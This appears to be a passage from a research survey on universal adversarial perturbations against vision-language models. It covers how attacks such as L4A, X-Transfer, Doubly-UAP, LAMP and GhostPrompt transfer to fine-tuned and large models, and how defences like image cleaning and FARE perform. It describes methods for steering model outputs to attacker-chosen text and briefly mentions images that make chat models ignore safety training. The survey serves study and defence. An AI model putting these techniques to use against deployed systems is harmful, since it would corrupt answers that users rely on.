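Researchers studied whether perturbations survive fine-tuning before the attacks on VLP models appeared. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong (2022) considered an attacker who downloads a public model and computes one perturbation without knowing which tasks others will fine-tune the model for. They compared pre-trained models with their fine-tuned versions and found that the weights changed least in the lower layers, which are closest to the pixels. These layers mostly detect edges and textures, which are useful for almost any set of photographs.

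Their attack, L4A, therefore ignores the model's final output. In its basic form, it looks for the perturbation that makes the first layer respond as strongly as possible:

$$\max_\delta\ \mathbb E_x\,\|f_1(x+\delta)\|_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le 0.05 .$$

Here $f_1(x+\delta)$ is the set of numbers the first layer outputs, and the squared norm is the sum of their squares. The cap is a little above 12/255. Raising the activity everywhere is meant to stop the features that later layers use, such as the tyres and lamps of a car, from standing out. The strongest version also trains on random noise images of varying brightness and contrast, because a user's photographs may have different colour statistics from ImageNet's.

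Ban and Dong made their perturbations with ImageNet photographs and tested them on ten classification tasks, including cars, pets, aircraft, textures and house numbers. They define success as the error rate on the perturbed test images, so it includes mistakes the model would have made anyway. These are the averages over the ten tasks after fine-tuning:

| Pre-trained model | Best earlier attack | L4A, basic version | L4A with noise images |
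|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 (SimCLRv2) | 59.3% | 66.9% | 72.2% |
| ResNet50 (SimCLRv2) | 69.3% | 71.2% | 77.8% |
| ViT-B/16 (MAE) | 77.7% | 94.0% | 95.3% |

SimCLRv2 and MAE train models on images without labels or captions. The averages combine very different results. With ResNet101, the strongest version of L4A produced an error rate of 95.0% on pets but only 11.4% on house numbers.

The attack with the highest white-box success rate before fine-tuning did not transfer best to the fine-tuned models. On ResNet101, an improved PGD method, the best earlier attack, succeeded on 94.6% of ImageNet images before fine-tuning, while the basic L4A succeeded on 37.4%. After fine-tuning, L4A was ahead. When Ban and Dong applied their loss to different layers, the middle layers worked best on ImageNet and the lowest layers worked best on the new tasks.

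Ban and Dong attribute L4A's advantage to gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradients from consecutive images. It is 0.61 for L4A and close to zero for the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. They conclude that high alignment guarantees transfer through fine-tuning, but their data don't establish this. Among the seven other attacks in the comparison, the one with the lowest alignment transfers best. L4A also attacks a different layer from the others, which may matter more.

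More fine-tuning did not always protect the model. After five passes through the training data of STL10, a dataset with ten classes of objects, the model correctly classified 95.4% of clean images and 55.0% of perturbed ones. By the nineteenth pass, accuracy had risen to 97.0% on clean images but dropped to 29.0% on perturbed ones. Perhaps the later passes made the model rely more on fine textures that the perturbation disturbs.

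### How much fine-tuning is enough

Later studies disagree about the best layer to attack and about how much protection fine-tuning gives. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) chose the layer separately for each kind of pre-training. It attacked layer 1 of vision transformers trained with MAE, in agreement with Ban and Dong, but layer 8 of those trained with DINO or AugReg. The lowest layer is therefore not always the best one to attack in a transformer, and an attacker would have to find the best layer for CLIP by experiment. In the cross-task tests above, which used perturbations made for retrieval, FD-UAP's focus on low-level features gave it no clear advantage over ETU.

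*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compares two ways of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, while LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them, here in the attention layers. The researchers adapted three vision models to ImageNet classification in both ways, then attacked the adapted models with perturbations made on the original ones. Full fine-tuning greatly reduced the effect of the attacks, but LoRA did not stop them.

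*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports the opposite for full fine-tuning. Its universal attack, AdvEncoder, still performed very well after the researchers fine-tuned every layer of an image encoder. It also withstood pruning of 10% to 70% of the weights.

The two results are compatible if an attack's success depends on how far training moves the model from its starting point. *Renofeation* (2020) measured this distance for image classifiers and found that attacks made on the original model succeeded less often the further the weights had moved. The AdvEncoder test used only ten classes from each dataset, and learning those probably requires smaller changes than learning ImageNet classification. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because the STL10 model became more vulnerable as its training went on.

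These experiments used image-only encoders or tested only classification. For VLP models, *MAA* (2025) identifies unpredictable fine-tuning and the need to handle both images and text as the two main obstacles to transferring an attack. It points out that the surrogate is often fine-tuned too, so the perturbation may fit features that only that version uses.

The little direct evidence on universal perturbations suggests that transfer depends on the new task. Zheng and colleagues' noise, made on one fine-tuned version of BEiT-3, still did considerable damage to another, but both versions perform the same task on similar photographs. ETU lost most of its effect when transferred between ALBEF's retrieval and grounding versions, in both directions.

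An attacker might do better to compute the perturbation on the original pre-trained model than on a fine-tuned version of it, but none of these studies tests this for a VLP model. An experiment could fine-tune one CLIP encoder for several tasks, save a copy at regular intervals, and try the same perturbation on every copy. The success rate should fall steadily on every task if distance from the original weights matters most, but differ between copies that have moved equally far if the task matters more.

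## Effects on models that answer in text

A perturbation made using CLIP-type encoders changes a large VLM's text output only if its effect persists through every stage between the image encoder and that output.

### From pixels to words

Software first resizes the image to the encoder's input size. The encoder then produces a vector for each patch of the image. Unlike CLIP's retrieval score, a large VLM usually draws on all these patch vectors, which LLaVA takes from the encoder's second-to-last layer. A connecting layer converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. LLaVA's connecting layer converts each patch vector separately, while BLIP2's condenses all of them into 32 vectors. The language model receives the result together with the question $q$ and writes its answer $y$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

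$$P(y\mid x+\delta,\,q)=\prod_{t}P\big(y_t\mid c(f(x+\delta)),\,q,\,y_{<t}\big).$$

Here $f$ gives the patch vectors, $c$ is the connecting layer and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens already written. The perturbation $\delta$ enters only through $c(f(x+\delta))$. The question and the language model's weights do not change.

The corruption can weaken at several points. Resizing a pattern from 224 to 448 pixels doubles the width of its details, so the encoder may respond to them differently. If the connecting layer is linear, with matrix $W$, a change $\Delta$ in the patch vectors becomes $W\Delta$, and any part of $\Delta$ that $W$ maps to zero never reaches the language model. The language model may also not need the image to answer some questions, such as the colour of a stop sign, which it can answer from general knowledge.

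Each word's dependence on the earlier words, $y_{<t}$, helps the attacker. Suppose a model would usually begin a caption with "A dog", but the perturbation makes "A book" more likely. Once the model has written "book", words about covers and pages become more probable, even if the image vectors still contain some information about the dog. One early error can therefore spoil a whole caption, while errors can't build up this way in a one-word answer.

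Because many large VLMs reuse the same encoders, *VEAttack* targets only the encoder, not the language model, although its abstract doesn't describe the perturbations as universal. *MADA-Attack*, which does make universal perturbations, reports that a model's attention to images and to text varies from layer to layer. The effect of a corrupted image may therefore depend on the layer at which the model uses it.

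### X-Transfer on four large VLMs

Huang and colleagues tested X-Transfer on OpenFlamingo, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2, none of whose encoders was among the surrogates. The perturbation was designed only to move CLIP embeddings, so these tests change both the model and the task. Two of the datasets test captioning. The other two test question answering: OK-VQA asks questions that require outside knowledge, and VizWiz contains questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken. These are the relative falls in CIDEr (for captions) and accuracy (for answers) with the pool of 64 surrogates:

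| Victim | MSCOCO captions | Flickr30K captions | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 53.3% | 46.8% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA | 29.6% | 24.7% | 31.5% | 40.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6% | 25.7% | 17.6% | 4.0% |
| BLIP2 | 64.1% | 52.8% | 53.7% | 67.3% |

X-Transfer damaged captioning far more than the earlier attacks did. The best of the earlier attacks lowered MSCOCO scores by 22.9% on OpenFlamingo, 17.2% on LLaVA, 12.1% on MiniGPT-4 and 13.0% on BLIP2.

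The encoder alone doesn't determine how much accuracy a model loses. MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2 use the same type of encoder, but on VizWiz one loses 4.0% of its accuracy and the other 67.3%. They differ in their connecting layers, language models and input sizes. The 224-pixel perturbation must be stretched to 448 pixels for MiniGPT-4 but only to 364 for BLIP2. Testing both models at the same input size would show how much of the gap comes from resizing.

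Huang and colleagues list the same encoder and input size for OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, yet the caption score falls almost twice as far on OpenFlamingo. If the encoders are in fact the same, this is good evidence that the later stages matter. However, the standard release of LLaVA-1.5 uses a separate version of the encoder for 336-pixel images, so the encoders differ if Huang and colleagues tested that release.

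The 4.0% on MiniGPT-4 is also lower than the 8.7% that TRM-UAP achieved with a perturbation made on a single ImageNet classifier. Some VizWiz questions have no answer because the photograph is too poor, and a model that declines to answer them is correct. A perturbation that makes a model decline more often could therefore raise its score on those questions while lowering it on others. This might explain a small net loss, but Huang and colleagues don't break the results down by question type.

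Adding surrogates helped less consistently here than in the tests on CLIP encoders. Going from 32 to 64 surrogates increased the damage to captions for all four models on both datasets, but reduced the damage on VizWiz for all four. The pool of 64 includes another EVA-CLIP model about the same size as the one in MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2, which may explain part of the gain in captioning. With this pool, the fall in BLIP2's MSCOCO score grew from 52.9% to 64.1%, but MiniGPT-4's fall grew by only four points, so the similar encoder can't be the whole explanation.

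### Steering every image towards one text

The targeted form of X-Transfer moves all images towards a text $t^*$ that the attacker chooses. With $f_i$ and $g_i$ as the image and text encoders of surrogate $i$, it solves

$$\max_\delta\ \mathbb E_x\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{sim}\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,g_i(t^*)\big).$$

Huang and colleagues made perturbations for ten target texts and tested them first on the nine CLIP encoders from their main experiments. For zero-shot classification, they added the target text to each dataset's list of labels and counted a success whenever an encoder classified the image as the target text. With 64 surrogates, the success rate averaged 80.4% over eight datasets. It was 100% on CIFAR-10 but only 54.5% on Stanford Cars and 57.2% on ImageNet, which has a hundred times as many labels as CIFAR-10.

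The attack was less successful in retrieval, where the target text is ranked against thousands of real captions instead of a short list of labels. The encoders ranked the target text first for 42.3% of MSCOCO images. In the other direction, Huang and colleagues used the target text as a search query over 3,900 images, one of which carried the perturbation. That image ranked 168th on average, far better than the 1,950th or so expected by chance, although a few very poor ranks could have raised the average. Someone searching for the text would still often not see the image among the first results.

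A large VLM must write the target text itself rather than choose it from a list. Huang and colleagues measured the overlap between the captions and the target with BLEU-4, which compares runs of up to four words and reaches 100 when two texts are identical. With 64 surrogates, the MSCOCO scores averaged 17.8 on OpenFlamingo, 15.2 on BLIP2, 14.2 on LLaVA and 11.3 on MiniGPT-4. They nevertheless conclude that the responses "closely match the targeted text description".

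The scores don't support that conclusion. An average of 14.2 could arise if one caption in seven matched the target exactly and the others shared nothing with it, or if every caption contained a few of the target's words. BLEU-4 also scores paraphrases low, so the captions might express the target's meaning more often than the scores suggest. But Huang and colleagues don't report a score for captions of unaltered images, which would show how much overlap arises by chance. Counting the captions that express the target's meaning would test the claim directly.

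The targeted attack disrupts the original captions. It lowered CIDEr by 45.9% on LLaVA, compared with 29.6% for the untargeted perturbation, and it also did more damage on OpenFlamingo and MiniGPT-4. On BLIP2 it did less, lowering CIDEr by 52.2% compared with 64.1%. A model can therefore lose the right description without adopting the attacker's. *VisInject* (2026) scores disruption and injection (getting the attacker's content into the answer) separately across 6,615 pairs of responses.

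Other researchers look for universal images that make chat models ignore their safety training. Huang and colleagues consider it unfair to compare these attacks directly with their own, because the aims differ.

### Doubly-UAP: corrupting what attention passes on

X-Transfer targets the encoder's final embedding, which many large VLMs don't use directly. Doubly-UAP, an attack from 2024, instead targets calculations in the middle of the encoder. It is called "doubly" universal because the same perturbation is meant to work on any image and with any question. Huang and colleagues class it as white-box because the attacker needs the victim's image encoder, though no labels, text or language model.

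Inside a vision transformer, each layer updates the patch vectors through attention, the kind of weighted averaging that C-PGC's generator also uses. Patch $i$ collects the value vectors $v_j$ of the patches:

$$z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \sum_j a_{ij}=1 .$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ determine where information comes from, and the value vectors are that information. The attack minimizes the cosine similarity between the value vectors of the altered image and those of the original.

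Its developers analysed the parts of the attention mechanism layer by layer and chose to attack the value vectors in the middle layers, which they identified as the weak point. For the 336-pixel CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5, they attacked layers 14 to 17. Their plots of a perturbed image's value vectors showed vertical stripes, meaning that the vectors of different patches had become nearly the same. In the formula, if every $v_j$ equals the same vector $v$, then $z_i=v$ for every patch, whatever the weights are, and the layer passes on no information about what is where in the image.

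The stripes also appeared in layers 9 and 23, which the developers describe as the disruption spreading to other layers. That makes sense for layer 23, but layer 9 comes before the layers under attack, and information in the encoder flows only forwards. The perturbation must therefore have altered layer 9 before reaching the attacked layers. The plots show damage in the middle layers but don't show that it starts there.

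A comparison with attacks on the encoder's output is more informative. The next table gives the percentage of captions whose similarity to the caption of the original image fell below 0.7. A few did so even without a perturbation, apparently because the models don't always word a caption the same way.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 6.9% |
| Away from the original image's embedding | 33.1% | 42.9% |
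| Away from the correct label's text embedding | 46.6% | 91.4% |
| Doubly-UAP | 95.3% | 99.1% |

On LLaVA-1.5, attacking the value vectors works far better than attacking the embedding. This could be because value vectors are especially vulnerable, or because LLaVA-1.5 takes patch vectors as input and an attack on the embedding leaves them partly intact. On InstructBLIP, an attack on the embedding that uses the correct labels does almost as well as Doubly-UAP, which attacks the value vectors.

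How vulnerable a model appears can also depend on the loss the attacker uses to measure the change a perturbation causes. A shorter test on LLaVA-1.5 compared three losses. On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the attack's success rate was 98.2% with cosine similarity, 45.7% with a loss based on standard deviation and 33.8% with squared distance. On classification, cosine similarity and squared distance both reached about 94%, while the loss based on standard deviation reached 70.1%.

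On VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, Doubly-UAP lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 80.0% to 0.3%, but InstructBLIP's only from 75.6% to 46.8%. LLaVA-1.5 also fell to 0.7% on ScienceQA, where random guessing would do much better, which suggests that the model has stopped giving usable answers. In the published examples, it repeats a meaningless phrase. The attack does not target the language model directly, but the image vectors it produces are apparently so unlike those of ordinary images that the model can no longer produce coherent text.

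InstructBLIP kept more than half of its accuracy on VQAv2 even though almost all its captions changed. The model uses the same encoder for both tasks, so the question probably supplies some of the information lost from the image. InstructBLIP's connecting layer, which condenses the image much as BLIP2's does, may also filter out some of the corruption.

The perturbation made for LLaVA-1.5 also worked on the original LLaVA, whose VQAv2 accuracy fell from 56.6% to 2.1%. The two models have different language models but share an encoder, so this result shows transfer between language models but does not test transfer between encoders. Doubly-UAP uses a perturbation cap of 16/255, a third higher than X-Transfer's, so the two methods' results on LLaVA are not comparable.

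### LAMP: when only some of the images are perturbed

Some large VLMs take several images at once, for instance to compare two photographs or follow events in a video. An attacker who places an advertisement on a web page controls only one or two of the images such a model processes. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) presents universal perturbations designed for this situation.

Unlike X-Transfer and Doubly-UAP, LAMP computes its perturbations on a complete large VLM, including its language model. The surrogate is Mantis-CLIP, an open model that accepts several images. In the standard setting, the attack learns two perturbations, each capped at 12/255, and adds them to two images in each input. Training used 17,000 examples and took about 48 GPU-hours.

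The new idea is to make the perturbed images affect the clean ones through the language model's attention. Let $C$ be the clean tokens (from the text and the unaltered images), $N$ the tokens of the perturbed images, and $\bar a_{ij}$ the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, averaged over the language model's layers and over the parallel copies of the attention calculation within each layer. The attack minimises what Ishmam and colleagues call a contagious loss:

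$$L_{\text{contagious}}=-\sum_{i\in C,\,j\in N}\bar a_{ij}.$$

Perturbed tokens can change how the model represents a clean image without changing the image's pixels. Suppose a clean token receives the value 1 from other clean tokens and −1 from perturbed ones. If 10% of its attention goes to the perturbed tokens, the result is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the attack raises that share to 60%, the result is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

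Four other losses accompany this one. One lowers the probability of the correct answer, and another pushes the language model's internal vectors away from their values for the clean input. A third makes the attention patterns for clean and perturbed inputs differ. It uses one of the largest differences instead of the average, because an average can hide a big change in one part of the pattern. The last loss weakens the link between an image and its label in the prompt, such as "image 1", so that the attack depends less on the order of the images.

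Ishmam and colleagues tested LAMP on five multi-image benchmarks. Adding the contagious loss to the first three losses raised the ASR on Mantis-CLIP by 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. In a separate analysis of one benchmark, Mantis-Eval, the paper attributes a 12-point gain to this loss, from 61.1% to 73.4%. But the ASR without it is 70.3% in the paper's main ablation, which makes the gain only 3 points. The smaller gain is more consistent with the other results.

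The same analysis also reports that a contamination index rose from 0.14 to 0.31 when the attack used the contagious loss. But the index multiplies the difference between clean and perturbed tokens by the attention between them, which is exactly what the loss increases, so the rise doesn't show that the model misunderstands the clean images. Asking the model questions about those images alone would test this.

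The position of the perturbed images mattered somewhat. The attack worked best on the first two images, slightly less well on the last two, and worst on the first and last. In a language model of this kind, a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so perturbed images at the front can influence all the images after them. This explains why perturbing the first two images worked best, but not why perturbing the first and last worked less well than perturbing the last two. Perturbing two images instead of one made the attack much more effective, but perturbing more than two added little.

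For comparison, Ishmam and colleagues ran X-Transfer and other universal attacks on Mantis-CLIP. One of these was *Pandora's Box*, which needs only a model's inputs and outputs. These are the success rates:

| Attack | Mantis-Eval | NLVR2 | BLINK | Q-Bench | MVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Transfer | 52.8% | 22.4% | 62.2% | 40.9% | 57.1% |
| Pandora's Box | 57.6% | 26.6% | 65.5% | 46.6% | 60.6% |
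| Doubly-UAP | 56.9% | 30.6% | 63.7% | 44.8% | 61.6% |
| LAMP | 73.4% | 52.7% | 84.5% | 71.4% | 77.7% |

LAMP leads X-Transfer by 25 points on average, but LAMP was trained on Mantis-CLIP, so the table compares a white-box attack with one that had no white-box access to that model.

A second comparison, on captioning and question answering, includes models that LAMP was not trained on. On LLaVA, LAMP scores 73.1% for MSCOCO captions and 74.5% for OK-VQA, against 29.6% and 31.5% for X-Transfer. The two X-Transfer figures are identical to those of Huang and colleagues, so they probably come from that earlier paper instead of a new test. It is also unclear what the figures measure, because the table describes them as success rates based on CIDEr and accuracy, while the text describes them as the similarity between the model's output and the word "Unknown". LAMP may well be the stronger attack,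 but a fair test would run both on the same unseen model with the same measure.

Perturbations usually work best on their own surrogate, but LAMP's average ASR over the five benchmarks was 71.9% on its surrogate, Mantis-CLIP, and 79.9% on Qwen-VL-Chat, an unrelated model. Ishmam and colleagues count any incorrect output as a success, even on questions the model would have got wrong anyway, so a weaker model would appear easier to attack. C-PGC and ETU also scored higher on Qwen-VL-Chat, which fits this explanation, although Doubly-UAP scored lower.

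Ishmam and colleagues attribute the transfer to the similar attention mechanisms in most language models. This can't fully explain it, because the perturbation reaches the language model only through the image encoder. Mantis-SIGLIP has a different encoder from the surrogate, yet LAMP averaged 71.9% on both. Subtracting each model's error rate on clean images would show how much of this is transfer. Some of the figures for competing attacks need checking, since one attack has the same five scores on VILA-1.5 and LLaVA-v1.6.

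### GhostPrompt: one text for many images

An attacker can also keep the text fixed and let the images vary. The attacker publishes a ready-made prompt that ends with a short adversarial text. When users copy the prompt and add their own unaltered images, the model gives a reply the attacker chose in advance, such as "I'm sorry", instead of doing the task. Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *GhostPrompt*, mainly assume that the attacker has full access to the victim model, on the grounds that shared prompts often state which model they are for.

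Tests of the attack used images from MSCOCO and ImageNet and counted a success when the response matched the chosen reply. For four replies, from "Yes" to a short sentence, the success rate was 57% to 64% on MiniGPT-4, 54% to 61% on BLIP2, 47% to 55% on InstructBLIP and 32% to 36% on LLaVA-1.5. One text can work on many images, but it fails on a large share of them.

Zeng and colleagues report that GhostPrompt achieved an average relative improvement of more than 30% over earlier attacks. It made MiniGPT-4 reply "Yes" for 64% of MSCOCO images, compared with 43% for the best competing attack. On LLaVA-1.5, the rates were 36% and 33%. The rate without adversarial text would be a useful baseline, because the true answer to some questions about images is "yes".

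### Mostly older, open models

The evidence on large VLMs comes mainly from open models that are now two or three years old. OpenFlamingo, MiniGPT-4, BLIP2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 all date from 2023, and GhostPrompt, which appeared in July 2026, uses only models from that group. The newest model attacked in the LAMP experiments is one that Ishmam and colleagues call Qwen-2.5. They cite a report on a language model for it, so it is unclear exactly which version with image input they used.

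Of the studies reported here, only the targeted attack by Lu and colleagues was tested on closed models. It succeeded on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which shows that a universal perturbation can affect a commercial system whose encoder the attacker has never seen. Success rates on models released since are hard to predict from this result, because those models may use other encoders, divide large images into several pieces or train the encoder together with the language model. Each of these would change how a model turns an image into text, and the studies don't test the effects of these changes.

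## Defences and what they cost

A defender can clean each image before the model receives it, make the model itself more robust, or try to detect perturbed images. A universal perturbation should be easier to defend against than a sample-specific one, because the same pattern recurs across images. How much this helps depends on how easily the attacker can switch to a new pattern.

### What a fixed pattern gives away

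Anyone who has both an original image and its perturbed copy can subtract one from the other to get the perturbation $\delta$, except where software has cut values off at 0 or 255. Without originals, a defender can average $n$ perturbed images:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i+\delta)=\bar x+\delta .$$

The defender can estimate $\bar x$ roughly from ordinary photographs. If the colour values at one position have a standard deviation of 60 brightness levels, the average over 2,500 images has a standard error of 1.2 levels, which is small enough to reveal a change of 12 levels. The defender can then subtract $\delta$ from any later image that contains it.

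To find those images, the defender can multiply each colour value by the corresponding entry of $\delta$ and add up the results. The pattern raises this sum by $\sum_j\delta_j^2$, or about 21.7 million if all 150,528 entries are at +12 or −12. If the colour values in an image varied independently, the standard deviation of the sum would be only about 280,000. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are similar, so the true standard deviation is larger, but even if it were ten times as large, the pattern would raise the sum by nearly eight standard deviations. This calculation assumes that nobody has cropped or resized the image.

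A third option is to train the model against the pattern. The developer looks for encoder weights $w$ that keep the loss low even under the worst shared perturbation:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb E_x\,L_w(x+\delta).$$

Training against a universal perturbation $\delta$ can take less compute than training against sample-specific attacks, because the developer can keep $\delta$ from one batch to the next instead of computing a new perturbation for every image. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* took this approach with image classifiers.

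All three options are weaker against an attacker who computes a new pattern. The five GoogLeNet perturbations described earlier were almost perpendicular, so a detector built for one of them would respond at most a tenth as strongly to the others. Subtracting the wrong pattern would add more noise. Making a new pattern also takes little compute. HRA took less than ten minutes, and X-Transfer with one encoder per step took 0.3 GPU-days.

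Detecting known perturbations still helps against attackers who download one instead of making their own. Huang and colleagues have published X-TransferBench, a collection of their own perturbations and those from the earlier attacks they tested. Defenders can use the same collection to build a detector or test a model.

### Cleaning the image first

A defender who doesn't know the pattern can process every image in a way that should damage small perturbations more than the picture itself. Fang and colleagues tested several defences against C-PGC, which perturbs the image and changes one word of the caption. Three smooth the image, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. NRP is a network trained to remove adversarial noise. DiffPure adds random noise, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove it along with the perturbation. LanguageTool, which corrects text, is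 the only one that works on the caption.

These are the success rates for text retrieval on Flickr30K at R@1, with ALBEF as the surrogate:

| Defence | ALBEF (surrogate) | TCL | X-VLM | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-ResNet | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.13% | 62.11% | 20.53% | 43.10% | 54.40% | 44.79% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 37.92% | 32.40% | 19.31% | 42.49% | 50.00% | 29.65% |
| Median smoothing | 53.13% | 39.54% | 20.43% | 46.31% | 57.90% | 33.75% |
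| Average smoothing | 29.09% | 29.61% | 17.89% | 42.98% | 49.74% | 27.55% |
| JPEG compression | 59.30% | 42.34% | 21.65% | 41.26% | 53.50% | 37.01% |
| DiffPure | 64.34% | 65.22% | 66.06% | 78.08% | 82.25% | 70.45% |
| NRP | 32.33% | 20.19% | 14.63% | 48.40% | 59.72% | 30.28% |
| NRP and LanguageTool | 29.05% | 21.33% | 15.55% | 47.19% | 56.82% | 28.23% |

NRP cuts the attack's success rate on ALBEF by almost two thirds but raises it slightly on both CLIP models. Fang and colleagues call NRP with LanguageTool a decent choice of defence. In text retrieval, this combination does no better than average smoothing, which just replaces each pixel with the mean of its neighbourhood. The success rate averaged over the six models is 33.0% with the combination and 32.8% with average smoothing. In image retrieval, the average is about three percentage points lower with the combination.

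The changed word may explain why cleaning does so little for CLIP. Image filters can't restore the caption, and HRA's changed word alone made CLIP ViT-B/16 fail on about 36% of the text retrievals it otherwise got right. LanguageTool doesn't solve this problem either. In the retrieval examples that Fang and colleagues show, the inserted word is an ordinary adverb, so a spelling checker would find nothing to correct. Even deleting the adverb wouldn't recover the word it replaced.

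DiffPure raises the attack's success rate on five of the six models and more than triples it on X-VLM. Fang and colleagues explain that the denoising can also remove texture or meaning that the models need. If so, the figures in that row include harm from both the attack and the defence.

The defence itself seems to do most of the harm. Without DiffPure, the success rates on ALBEF, TCL and X-VLM range from 20.53% to 90.13%, but with it they all lie between 64% and 67%. In image retrieval, the rates with DiffPure are even closer, at 74.63%, 74.80% and 75.19%. A perturbation that affects these models so differently is unlikely to have nearly the same effect on all three after cleaning. DiffPure probably removes most of the perturbation, along with a similar amount of useful detail on each model.

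The evaluation lacks a control that runs each defence on unperturbed images with their original captions. If a model originally matched 100 pairs, lost 60 after cleaning alone, and lost 66 when the images and captions were also attacked, the attack would account for only about six of the 66 losses. Testing cleaned, unperturbed images with only the caption word changed would separate the effects of the image and text attacks. Smoothing, JPEG and NRP need the same control, since any of them may lower retrieval accuracy on its own.

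### Fine-tuning the encoder on attacked images

Adversarial fine-tuning continues a model's training on images that an attack has altered. Each step computes the most harmful perturbation for every image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the harm. TeCoA, a method from 2023, does this for CLIP's image encoder using the labelled photographs of ImageNet. If $f$ is the encoder and $L$ penalises a wrong label, TeCoA solves

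$$\min_f\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f(z),y_i\big).$$

For an image of a dog, for instance, $z$ is the perturbed image and $y_i$ is the label "dog". The encoder has to keep $z$ closer to the text for "dog" than to the texts for ImageNet's other classes.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out two problems with this objective. It protects the ImageNet labels but may distort how images relate to other texts. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding, so training can change that length freely. Large VLMs that use the unscaled embedding may then receive vectors unlike those they learned from.

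Their own method, FARE, needs no labels or texts. It keeps a copy $f_0$ of the original encoder and makes the new encoder reproduce its output even when the image is under attack:

$$\min_f\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|f(z)-f_0(x_i)\big\|_2^2 .$$

If the loss is small, the embeddings of unaltered images also stay close to the originals. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between an image and any text can then change only a little. The change is at most twice the distance between the image's original and new embeddings, divided by the length of the longer one. If both embeddings have length 10 and lie 0.5 apart, no similarity changes by more than 0.1.

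Both methods also apply to universal perturbations, because the best shared perturbation can't do more damage on average than the best perturbation for each image:

$$\max_{\delta}\,\mathbb E_x\,L(x+\delta)\ \le\ \mathbb E_x\,\max_{\delta_x}\,L(x+\delta_x).$$

Adversarial training makes a model robust only to perturbations within the cap used in training. Schlarmann and colleagues train with caps of 2/255 and 4/255, well below the 12/255 that most universal attacks use.

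They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 with two passes through ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train the original CLIP. They then put the new encoders into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining anything else. The number after each method's name in the following table is the cap used in fine-tuning, in units of 1/255. The attacks are white-box and compute a fresh perturbation for each image.

| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy, no attack | Average over 13 other datasets, no attack | Same 13 datasets, attack at 4/255 | LLaVA captions (CIDEr), no attack | LLaVA captions, attack at 4/255 |
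|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 115.5 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA-2 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 27.0% | 98.4 | 30.3 |
| FARE-2 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 20.5% | 109.9 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA-4 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 31.9% | 88.3 | 35.3 |
| FARE-4 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 32.4% | 102.4 | 40.9 |

TeCoA-2, which was trained with ImageNet labels, is more accurate than the original encoder on ImageNet but loses an average of 13 points on the other datasets. FARE-2 loses an average of only six. Some datasets show larger losses than these averages. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in ten classes, accuracy falls from 62.6% to between 18% and 26% with all four fine-tuned encoders, and FARE does worse than TeCoA at the same cap.

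FARE-4's lead over TeCoA-4 at 4/255 comes almost entirely from PCAM, a set of tissue images with only two classes. FARE-4 scores 50.2% there under attack, about the same as guessing. Without PCAM, both encoders average about 31%. FARE's advantage is that it preserves more accuracy on unaltered images.

That advantage matters most in large VLMs, where the language model was trained on the original encoder's output. With FARE-2, LLaVA's caption score on unaltered images drops by 5%, compared with 15% for TeCoA-2. The FARE loss alone doesn't guarantee such a small drop, because as written it constrains only the final embedding, while LLaVA uses patch vectors from an earlier layer.

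FARE-2 and TeCoA-2 also make LLaVA more likely to hallucinate, or report objects that aren't in the image. On a hallucination test, its F1 score (higher is better) fell from 84.5 with the original encoder to 80.8 with FARE-2 and 75.9 with TeCoA-2.

*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains CLIP from scratch on web-scale data with attacked images, then also attacks the images while training LLaVA to follow instructions. It reports about 20% better robustness on ImageNet than the previous best models, about 30% better in captioning, and fewer hallucinations than its baselines. If that holds up, the hallucinations that come with FARE and TeCoA may be due to fine-tuning a finished model rather than to robustness itself. This defence takes more compute than fine-tuning because a developer must repeat CLIP's pre-training and attack the images throughout.

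### Universal perturbations against hardened encoders

Huang and colleagues tested X-Transfer on FARE-2 and TeCoA-2, using the usual L-infinity version of the attack and its L2 (Euclidean) and patch versions. The figures are relative falls in accuracy, averaged over eight classification datasets. For comparison, the last column gives the averages for the nine ordinary encoders with the pool of 64 surrogates.

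| Perturbation | FARE-2 | TeCoA-2 | Ordinary encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, cap of 12/255 | 13.4% | 6.6% | 75.6% |
| L2 | 58.3% | 27.0% | 89.7% |
| Patch | 96.2% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

Fine-tuning against changes of 2/255 gives substantial protection against a universal perturbation six times as large, but the protection varies by dataset. FARE-2 loses 33.0% of its accuracy on traffic signs and 1.9% on STL10.

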